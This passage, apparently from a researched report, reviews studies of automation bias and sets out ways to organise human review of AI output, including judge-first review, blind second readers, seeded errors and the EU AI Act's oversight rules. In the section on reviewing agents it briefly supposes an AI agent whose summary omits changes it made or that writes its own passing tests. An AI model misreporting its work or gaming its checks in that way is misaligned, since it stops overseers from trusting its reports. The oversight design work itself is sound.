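These results are less encouraging than earlier work by Bowman and colleagues, who found that people talking to a language model could beat both unaided people and the model alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that on factual questions, people who exchanged more than one message with the model were less likely to answer correctly. They suspect that the successful participants answered for themselves when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model, but people may also have talked longer about harder questions, which would produce the same pattern. Copying selectively works while people know things that the model doesn't, but it will stop working as models learn more.

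### Twenty minutes of research

In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, people had much more time and better tools. The researchers paid 106 freelancers $17.50 for each of 48 questions on similar subjects. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was. They then read the AI's answer, which was right 75% of the time, and searched the web for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate. Half also received a list of AI-written questions they could research to check the AI's answer.

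| Who answered | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| The AI alone | 75% |
| People who saw its answer and did research | 74% |
| People who also had its list of questions to research | 73% |
| Ten people who did research without any AI | 73% |

Participants could have matched or slightly beaten their own scores in a few seconds by accepting every answer. The lists of questions did not help either, and experts later judged that only about 40% of the questions were likely to lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

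On average, doing research also made people more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research did help them tell the two apart. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. In their view, people who found support for any part of the AI's answer became more confident in its conclusion.

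This explanation is plausible, but someone who looks hard for an error and finds none has some reason to become more confident. A firmer test would take the questions the AI got wrong and compare how well people answered them with and without seeing its answers. The group without AI could provide that comparison, but it had only ten members, and the published averages combine the questions the AI got right with those it got wrong.

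The scores of those ten people, who had not seen the AI's answers, varied far more than the others' scores. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the answers, while two scored 50% and 58%. The sample is tiny, but seeing the answers may have moved both good and bad researchers' scores closer to the AI's own. If so, showing AI answers to the best reviewers could make them worse at correcting the AI's errors.

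### Making people answer for their decisions

Reviewers may check more carefully if they expect to have to explain their decisions. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested this with 181 participants in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000). Participants held accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias.

However, the experiment's result may reflect motivation, since people who expect to account for their performance might try harder at everything. If so, a bonus or a more interesting task could work just as well. The difference matters because an organisation that asks reviewers to justify their decisions wants them to weigh the evidence differently, and extra effort might fade once the requirement becomes routine.

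*Automation bias*, a simulator study by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, found, however, that making professional pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but this comparison was made after the fact, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. The imposed accountability may also have had little effect because professional pilots already feel accountable.

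Experiments with cash bonuses suggest that motivation alone often isn't enough to make reviewers more accurate. In Recchia's first study, telling people about a possible £6 bonus did not improve their accuracy. In the second, the researchers paid later participants $15 for every right answer, and those who had only the AI's answer averaged 74%. Participants were not randomly assigned to the bonus, but these figures show no clear sign of a large effect of motivation.

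Effort helps most when reviewers can spot the mistake just by looking, as they could in Skitka's cockpit simulation. A reviewer who does not understand contract law may try very hard and still not recognise a bad legal argument.

### When rejecting an answer means more work

A review procedure can unintentionally discourage corrections, for example by making reviewers fill in a form only when they reject the AI's answer. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) studied this in the annotation experiment with 2,784 participants that the *International AI Safety Report* cites.

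Participants looked at tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. Each table came with a figure that an AI had supposedly extracted, and the participant had to say whether it was correct. A random half only had to choose "correct" or "incorrect". The other half also had to enter the right figure whenever they chose "incorrect". The researchers measured performance on the last seven tables, four of which came with a wrong figure.

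People who had to supply the right figure rejected fewer of the AI's figures, so they missed more of its errors but wrongly rejected fewer correct figures. Their overall accuracy was slightly higher, at 68% compared with 66%, although this difference disappeared when the researchers adjusted for participants' characteristics. The extra work made people more willing to accept the AI's figures but did not make them less accurate overall.

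Making rejection harder is a bad choice if reviewers are there to catch the rare serious mistake, which is usually why organisations employ them. If the goal is to reduce total errors, it could look even better than it did here. Most real systems are right more often than three times in seven, so wrongly rejected good output would make up a larger share of the errors. Beck and colleagues suggest having one group of people flag errors and another correct them, so that rejecting an answer takes no more work than accepting it, but they did not test this.

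In the same experiment, trying to motivate participants with a bonus for the most accurate tenth made no meaningful difference. People caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required them to understand the rules for counting emissions. To catch that last kind, reviewers need the relevant knowledge or a colleague who has it.

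### Why a second reader should not see the first verdict

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, because one may spot a tumour that the other misses. Suppose each reader misses 20% of cancers. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will miss only 4% of cancers. But if the second reader knows that the first saw nothing, and therefore looks less carefully and misses 60% of the cancers that the first one missed, the pair will miss 12%. Records that two radiologists examined every image would not reveal this difference.

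*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that shows how strongly an earlier verdict can influence someone reading a mammogram. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale after seeing ratings that supposedly came from a new AI system. The first ten ratings they saw were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Radiologist right when the AI's rating was right | Radiologist right when the AI's rating was wrong |
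|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

As in Qazi's first trial, the gaps combine the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of right advice. A radiologist who accepted every rating on the last 40 mammograms would have been right 70% of the time. If the rates in the table apply to those mammograms, the inexperienced radiologists were right about 62% of the time and the very experienced ones about 71%, so only the very experienced group did at least as well as they would have by accepting every rating. Real systems should be wrong less often than 12 times in 40, and radiologists who see fewer errors might be even less prepared for them.

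This experiment used an AI's rating rather than a colleague's, but a second reader who sees the first reader's verdict is in much the same position. Similarly, in the field study of bullet and cartridge comparisons, examiners disagreed with a colleague's conclusion far less often when they knew what it was.

A reviewer's answer can also influence the AI's. In Everett's trial, doctors who answered first pasted their answers into the system along with the case. The researchers had instructed the AI to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but the transcripts suggested that it did not always do so. A safer design would give the AI only the case and add the doctor's answers after it had produced its analysis.

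Two reviewers who see the same AI output can also stop being independent, even if they never see each other's answers. Fogliato and colleagues found that radiologists who saw the AI's verdicts immediately agreed with one another more than those who answered before seeing them. They scored 0.55 compared with 0.49, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But their accuracy was only one point higher, so some of the extra agreement probably came from shared mistakes. An organisation that judges its reviews by how often reviewers agree could take this as a sign of improvement.

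Adding a second AI can make people more likely to accept wrong answers as well as correct ones. In *AI, Take the Wheel*, when both AIs gave the same correct answer, teams switched to it 82% of the time, compared with an average of 68%. When both gave the same wrong answer, the share of teams that abandoned a correct answer rose to more than 10%. Agreement between two AIs is good evidence only if they tend to make different mistakes, and models trained on similar data may not.

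Readers who work separately will still miss some of the same tumours, because some are hard for everyone to see. Independent reading also produces more false alarms. If each of two readers wrongly flags 5% of healthy women, and either flag is enough to call a woman back, nearly 10% of healthy women will be recalled needlessly. Programmes can reduce these false alarms by asking a third reader to settle disagreements, ideally one who doesn't know which reader or machine gave which answer.

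### Has anyone compared training with procedure?

Skitka's second student experiment comes closest to a direct comparison. In it, the lesson on automation bias, combined with an order to check, reduced commission errors, but the "Verify" prompt and having a partner did not.

Training did better than the two alternatives, but neither of them controlled what students saw or in what order. Students did not have to decide what to do before the aid gave its advice, and the partner was not an independent reader. So the experiment does not show that training can work better than judge-first review or an independent second reader.

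The experiment by Beck and colleagues offers another partial comparison. They varied the work involved in correcting the AI and randomly chose whether its first three figures were all right or all wrong. Seeing three errors at the start is a little like error-exposure training, but it had no meaningful effect on how people judged the later figures, whereas the change in procedure did. However, the researchers didn't tell participants that those first figures were wrong, while the students in Berlin could hardly miss the aid's failures.

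Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of medical diagnosis without AI suggesting that procedures used at the moment of decision, such as checklists and a pause before a final diagnosis, improve accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias in advance. But a checklist may help by reminding doctors of diseases they had forgotten, which has little to do with resisting an AI's answer.

In the trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues, a changed display helped doctors who had taken a course on AI. The trial doesn't show how the same display would affect doctors who hadn't taken the course, or whether the course or the display has the larger effect.

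Researchers could answer both questions by randomly assigning reviewers to four groups: training alone, judge-first review alone, both, or neither. The group with both would show whether the two remedies help each other. Judge-first review fails when people stick to a wrong first answer, and a course could give them practice in recognising when the AI's different answer is well supported.

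## How should review of AI output be set up, and do the rules ask for that?

The European Union's AI Act contains both remedies forensic scientists have debated. One clause concerns reviewers' awareness of automation bias, and another requires a procedure for checking certain matches.

### Awareness and procedure in the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the Act covers human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in education, credit scoring, asylum and criminal proceedings. Under paragraph 4(b) of the current text, given in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. Other parts of paragraph 4 cover understanding the system's limits, interpreting its output, and overruling or stopping it.

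Paragraph 5 applies only to remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces from a security camera. The organisation using the system may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

If these rules had covered the arrest in Reno, paragraph 4(b) would have given the officer a reminder that people trust software too much, and paragraph 5 would have prevented the arrest until two people had confirmed the match. But paragraph 5 is looser than a blind check in a forensic laboratory, because it does not expressly forbid the second person from seeing the first one's conclusion. According to a recital (an explanatory note at the start of the Act) reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the two people may come from different organisations and may include the person operating the system,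 and entries in the system's log can be enough to record their checks. The officer and a casino guard both believed the match, and they might have counted as the two people if the guard had the right training.

EU or national lawmakers can also waive the two-person rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone being detained.

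Neither paragraph applies yet, because the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas of use, such as education and asylum, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

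The Article 4 duty to promote AI literacy has applied since February 2025 and isn't limited to high-risk systems. Companies originally had to ensure that their staff were sufficiently AI-literate. Since July 2026 they have only had to "take measures to support the development of AI literacy", and need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. The legislators' main reason was the burden on smaller companies. There is little evidence that AI courses make people better at catching errors, so the weaker wording may not reduce protection much. But a company can now apparently comply by offering a course without checking whether anyone learned from it.

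Official guidance on Article 14 is still sparse. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) cover which systems count as high-risk and leave the requirements for those systems to later guidelines. A draft European standard on human oversight was open for public comment until 7 October 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body DIN. DIN describes the draft as not specific to any sector, so it probably won't specify what a radiology department should show its doctors first.

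### What does it take to make someone aware of a bias?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, give the most detailed analysis of paragraph 4(b). To their knowledge, it is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. The Act mentions no other, and they found no explanation for this in its legislative history.

Laux and Ruschemeier object that the Act puts this duty on the supplier, which is the wrong party or at least only one of the two that should bear it. The supplier designs the screen and writes the instructions, but automation bias also depends on workload, fatigue, training and accountability for mistakes, all of which the organisation using the system controls. Article 26 requires that organisation to choose overseers with the necessary competence and training, and Laux and Ruschemeier argue that this should include awareness of automation bias.

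They also expect some suppliers to treat the duty as a requirement to display a notice. They think a notice would not be enough, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a supplier has to find out whether its measures work. This reading is reasonable, but the courts cannot settle the question until the duties apply.

A supplier might also go too far and encourage users to distrust good output. The extra mistakes would harm the organisation using the system and the people it makes decisions about. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the legislators may have preferred people wrongly overruling machines to people wrongly obeying them, because overruling keeps decisions with humans. That preference is defensible, but it can increase the total number of errors, as the invented example of a warning showed.

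Breaches would be hard to prove, because one bad decision can't show that a reviewer was biased, and in many cases nobody can say what the unbiased decision would have been. In a hiring example from Laux and Ruschemeier, an AI picks three of ten women and four of ten men for interview, so the women's selection rate is 75% of the men's. If the supplier treats anything below 80% as unfair, the selection is unfair by that standard, but the employer may look at the applicants and consider it fair. Laux and Ruschemeier think a court would, for now, have to rely on psychologists, who could examine the information given to reviewers and how quickly the reviewers approved each output.

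Seeded errors could provide better evidence in some of these cases, because they are numerous and each has a known right answer. They would not help with disputes about what counts as fair.

Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards to refer to the current state of research on how people work with AI, including research on biases other than automation bias. This would stop a supplier from relying on a measure that has repeatedly failed. But the research is so limited that it could support very different choices. A supplier could cite Skitka's results with students to support a short lesson on automation bias, or Mosier's results with pilots to argue against one.

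Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, interprets paragraph 4(b) more practically. Its non-binding *Human oversight guideline* (2025) recommends training and a "forced error mode", in which the system deliberately produces some wrong outputs so that the organisation can see whether its reviewers notice. The duty concerns awareness, but this mode also trains reviewers by exposing them to errors and tests their performance, an approach with better experimental support than a notice.

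### Cases the reviewer can judge alone

A reviewer can often judge a case from the raw material, such as an X-ray, a benefit claim or two photographs of a face. Judge-first review suits these cases. The reviewer records an answer, a level of confidence and the main evidence, and the software locks this record before showing the AI's output. The reviewer can then change the answer, but must point to something in the material that justifies the change.

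Recording the evidence makes it harder to explain away later. If the officer in Reno had first written down how the two licences differed, he would have had to say why a face match outweighed those differences.

The organisation also needs a rule for disagreements, because reviewers may stick to a wrong first answer or change a right one because of later information. It can use a more reliable test if one exists. Otherwise, a second reviewer can judge the material without knowing either answer.

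Judging everything first takes a lot of time. If an office receives 1,000 AI outputs a week, of which 20 are wrong, and a first judgment takes six minutes, judging them all takes 100 hours, the full working week of two and a half people. Judging a random tenth takes 10 hours. The office could also judge the 50 cases with the highest stakes and a random tenth of the other 950. The last column assumes that errors are equally common in every kind of case.

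| Cases judged first | Number a week | Hours a week | Wrong outputs among them, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 20 |
| A random tenth | 100 | 10 | 2 |
| The 50 with the highest stakes and a random tenth of the rest | 145 | 14.5 | about 3 |

Reviewing a random tenth of the outputs takes a tenth of the work, but the sample contains only about a tenth of the errors. It is mainly useful for measuring how often the AI is wrong. One week's sample is too small for that, since about one week in eight it would contain no errors. After 13 weeks the office would have 1,300 first judgments. If settling the disagreements revealed 26 wrong outputs, the estimated error rate would be 2%, give or take about 0.8 percentage points. The estimate would be too low if the reviewers and the AI made some of the same mistakes.

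The sample has to be random because AI systems can fail on cases that look easy. If a manager picked the cases that looked difficult, the office would learn nothing about the rest. But the sample doesn't show how carefully reviewers treat the other 900 cases, which they see with the AI's answer.

### Ranked lists

Some systems return a list of candidates instead of one answer, such as possible fingerprint matches or job applicants. For fingerprint lists, the LSU-E worksheet's approach is to shuffle the candidates and reveal the ranking only after a first decision, and this suits other lists too. The reviewer should compare every candidate with the same written criteria, and the software should hide the scores until the reviewer has recorded a decision.

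The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, includes displaying outputs with confidence scores in its *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). This is useful because a real score helps a reviewer recognise a borderline result. The checklist does not specify when the reviewer should see the score, so an organisation can follow it and still show the score only after the reviewer's first decision.

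The same checklist recommends masking sensitive data that the reviewer does not need. The stated purpose is privacy, but masking also reduces contextual bias. A recruiter who can't see an applicant's photograph or a colleague's note can't be swayed by them.

Shuffling loses some of the time that a good ranking saves. But in a shuffled list of five, a reviewer reaches the right candidate at the third position on average, so an office could routinely shuffle only the top five and shuffle the whole list when the stakes are high. Someone searching for a useful document should normally keep the ranking, since overlooking a slightly better document does little harm.

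Shuffling also cannot help a good candidate whom the system left off the list, because a recruiter who receives the ten highest-scoring applicants out of 200 never sees the rest. The office can add two randomly chosen applicants from the other 190 without telling recruiters which they are. If recruiters regularly want to interview the added applicants, the cut-off is excluding people it should not.

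### Documents, code and the work of AI agents

Reviewers of AI-written contracts, computer programs and summaries have to see the AI's output, but they can decide what a good result would be before they look, because seeing the AI's version makes its choices look natural. The same applies to reviewing the work of an AI agent, which carries out a task in many steps by itself and can change files or send messages.

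For a summary, the reviewer notes the main points of the source. For a program, they write down what it must and must never do, and a few tests with known answers. For an agent asked to tidy a customer database, they might specify that duplicate entries should disappear, the number of distinct customers should stay the same, and no customer should receive an email.

The reviewer then inspects the work itself. For the agent, this means comparing the database before and after, and checking the log for emails. Until the reviewer has recorded a judgment, the software should hide the agent's statement of confidence, its summary, and any verdict from another reviewer or AI. It should also hide any report that all tests passed, especially if the same AI wrote the tests. The reviewer then compares the agent's summary with what they found. If the summary omits a change the agent made, that omission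 is another error.

Explanations can also mislead reviewers. EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) describes an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for patients in written cases. Their choices became less accurate when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. This is a reason to delay the AI's explanation but not to withhold it permanently, because a programmer, for example, may need to know why the AI chose an unusual method.

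Unlike a first diagnosis, criteria fixed in advance depend on foreseeing problems, and nobody can list every way a long piece of work might go wrong. The agent might meet all three requirements but also delete the customers' payment records. The reviewer should therefore finish by looking for anything unexpected and add criteria where necessary, but dropping a criterion because the AI failed to meet it should require a written reason.

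This design has less direct support than the other two. The judge-first experiments used X-rays, meals and medical cases, not contracts or code. The design also assumes that the reviewer can inspect the work in a reasonable time. If an agent takes thousands of steps, the reviewer can check a random sample and every step that would be hard to undo, such as a payment or a deletion.

### When the reviewer cannot tell

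None of these procedures gives a reviewer knowledge they lack. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that engineers often automate a task because the machine does it better than the operator, and then ask the operator to check the machine. In a passage that EDPS quotes, Bainbridge wrote that the person "has been given an impossible task". The freelancers who spent 20 minutes researching each of the AI's answers were in a similar position, and did no better than they would have by accepting every answer.

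Sometimes the reviewer can check part of the work. Someone who can't judge a legal argument may still be able to confirm that the cases it cites exist and contain the quoted sentences. An expert can divide a question into smaller ones that other people can answer without the AI. Some outputs can also be tested in ways that don't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a program or measuring a physical part.

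If no such check exists, the organisation has to find a qualified reviewer, wait for outcomes and learn from them, or limit what the system may decide, for example by letting it draft a medical letter but not change a dose. Adding an unqualified person's signature gives the organisation someone to blame but does not reduce the errors. The EDPS similarly says that systems that need frequent human intervention to avoid harm should not go into use until their makers have fixed them.

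An organisation may not realise that its reviewers are in this position, because they will still approve some outputs and reject others. But if they reject 30% of the wrong outputs and 30% of the right ones, they are not telling the two apart.

### Counting the errors that reviewers catch

To find out, the organisation can mix 50 outputs with known mistakes into the normal work. If reviewers catch 40, the estimated catch rate is 80%. The usual formula for the margin of error, at 95% confidence, is

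margin = 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50) ≈ 0.11.

The true rate is therefore 80%, give or take about 11 points. That estimate is precise enough to show that reviewers catch most of these mistakes, but not to compare two procedures. If reviewers caught 45 of 50 after a change, the ten-point improvement could easily be due to chance. Reliably detecting an improvement from 80% to 90% takes about 200 seeded errors under each procedure.

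The seeded errors also allow a rough estimate of how many real errors reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80% of all errors and find 16 real ones over the same period, there were about 20 real errors and they missed about four. This works only if the seeded errors are as hard to spot as the real ones. In the experiment by Beck and colleagues, people caught swapped digits far more often than errors that take specialist knowledge to spot, so seeding only typing mistakes would overstate how many real errors reviewers catch. The organisation should base its seeded errors on failures it has seen and report the results for each kind separately. With only ten seeded errors of a kind, though, the margin of error is about 25 percentage points.

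It should also count how often reviewers reject good output. In the office with 1,000 outputs a week, reviewers who catch 80% of the 20 wrong ones stop 16 errors. If they also reject 5% of the 980 right ones, they throw out 49 good outputs, about three for every error they catch. That might be acceptable when a second check can easily recover the good ones, but the catch rate alone would not show the problem.

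If fifty errors were seeded in one week, reviewers would see 70 wrong outputs instead of 20 and might become unusually alert. Spreading the same fifty over ten weeks, at five a week, would disturb the work less.

A seeded error must never reach a real patient or customer. AESIA would allow the forced error mode only in a test environment, because in live use it could cause a real mistake. EDPS recommends introducing such errors regularly whenever this wouldn't affect individuals or the reviewers' performance. Tests outside live work are safer, but people who know they are in a test probably check more carefully. Seeding live work gives a more realistic result. To do it safely, every seeded case must concern an invented person and the software must automatically cancel any approval. An organisation that can't guarantee this should use the test environment and assume that its real catch rate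 is lower than the test result.

### What training can add

Reviewers still need training in the procedure, including what to record before they see the AI's answer, how to justify a change and whom to call about a disagreement. They also need to know the reason for it. A reviewer who doesn't know why the software hides the AI's answer may ask a colleague what it was.

Reviewers also need practice on known errors, because the students in Berlin learned to check only the function they had seen fail. Old seeded errors make good training material if trainees find out immediately what they missed. In AESIA's example, a system proposes an unsuitable insulin dose based on a patient's abnormal blood values, and the doctor has to notice, mark the dose as wrong and enter the right one. The EDPS also warns that system updates can make earlier training obsolete.

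Reviewers also have to find the extra work acceptable. For *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran workshops in which four groups of three experts in psychology or computer science checked an AI's grading of student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. They were happier when they looked for the AI's particular weaknesses or made sure that borderline students got a fair grade. They also wanted to know exactly what their job was and to feel that they were contributing.

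These are the impressions of a dozen people under time pressure, and they don't show which approach catches the most errors. Reviewers may well dislike a procedure that works. But people who consider a check pointless will probably do it badly, and a request to check a sample, with the reasons explained, is easier to accept than an order to check everything.

Awareness training may be more useful for persuading reviewers to make a first judgment before seeing the AI's answer than for curing their bias. A reviewer who believes that only careless colleagues follow bad advice has little reason to spend six minutes on that judgment. Given the bias blind spot, a lecture may not change this belief, but the reviewer's own results might. A manager could privately show each reviewer which seeded errors they approved and what they had said about the same kind of case before seeing an AI's answer. Neal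 and Brodsky similarly advise experts to examine their track record instead of their motives.

Managers need training as well, since they set the deadlines. EDPS recommends it for top management, along with a maximum workload for each shift.

### Could the safeguards become a formality?

Any of these procedures can become a routine that nobody takes seriously. EDPS describes Australia's Robodebt system, which between 2016 and 2019 compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and demanded repayment of supposed debts. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many let them through without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. In Poland, a system used from 2014 to 2019 sorted job seekers into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could overrule it, but they had heavy workloads and little guidance, and some local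 managers discouraged or forbade them from doing so.

Awareness of automation bias would not have solved either problem, and judge-first review might not have either. A reviewer with too little time can type any answer to unlock the AI's, then switch to it, and the records would still contain a first judgment for every case.

Some signs of this are easy to find, such as first judgments that take only a few seconds, are no better than guesses, or almost always give way to the AI's answer. But a slow reviewer may also be paying no attention, so seeded errors remain the better test. Counting how often reviewers overrule the system, which the EDPS suggests as one performance measure, is riskier because a reviewer with a target for overruling can meet it by rejecting good output.

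European data protection law also restricts decisions based solely on automated processing when they have serious effects on people. According to *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a page from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), a decision still counts as solely automated if someone routinely applies the system's result without actually influencing it. Laux and Ruschemeier write that an organisation could meet the AI Act's oversight rules and still fall under this restriction.

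Even sincere reviewers may overlook the same problems as the rest of their organisation. EDPS reports a study by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring or lending decisions. They were no more likely to follow an AI designed to be fair than one that was not, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness. A blind second reader from the same company would probably have the same priorities. People affected by a decision therefore need a way to appeal to someone outside the team that made it.

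### Do they slow useful work too much?

In many cases, having reviewers make their own judgment before they see the AI's output isn't worth the time. When an AI sorts incoming emails into folders, for example, this would take longer than fixing the occasional mistake. *Human supervision and decision support systems* (2024), from France's data protection authority, CNIL, warns that review can also make decisions worse, because some people reject a system's suggestions on principle.

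The time spent per prevented error is a better guide than the total time the procedure takes. If the office spent 100 hours a week on first judgments and prevented ten errors that ordinary review would have missed, each would have taken ten hours to prevent. That is well worth it to prevent a wrongful arrest, but far too long for a misfiled email. If reviewers also overruled good outputs, the office would have to subtract the harm those mistakes caused from the benefit.

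An office can start by reviewing the random tenth, seed a few errors in it, and use the results to decide whether to review more. If the AI is wrong once in 5,000 outputs and the mistakes are easy to reverse, the office can cut the sample further. It should still review some outputs, because an update could change the error rate without anyone noticing.

Delay can be dangerous. When an AI flags a possible stroke on a brain scan, for example, a doctor should see the alert immediately. Another radiologist can read the scan later that day without knowing what the AI or the doctor concluded. This second reading may correct a wrong first decision while the patient is still in hospital, though it will not prevent one. It can also catch a stroke that the AI failed to flag.
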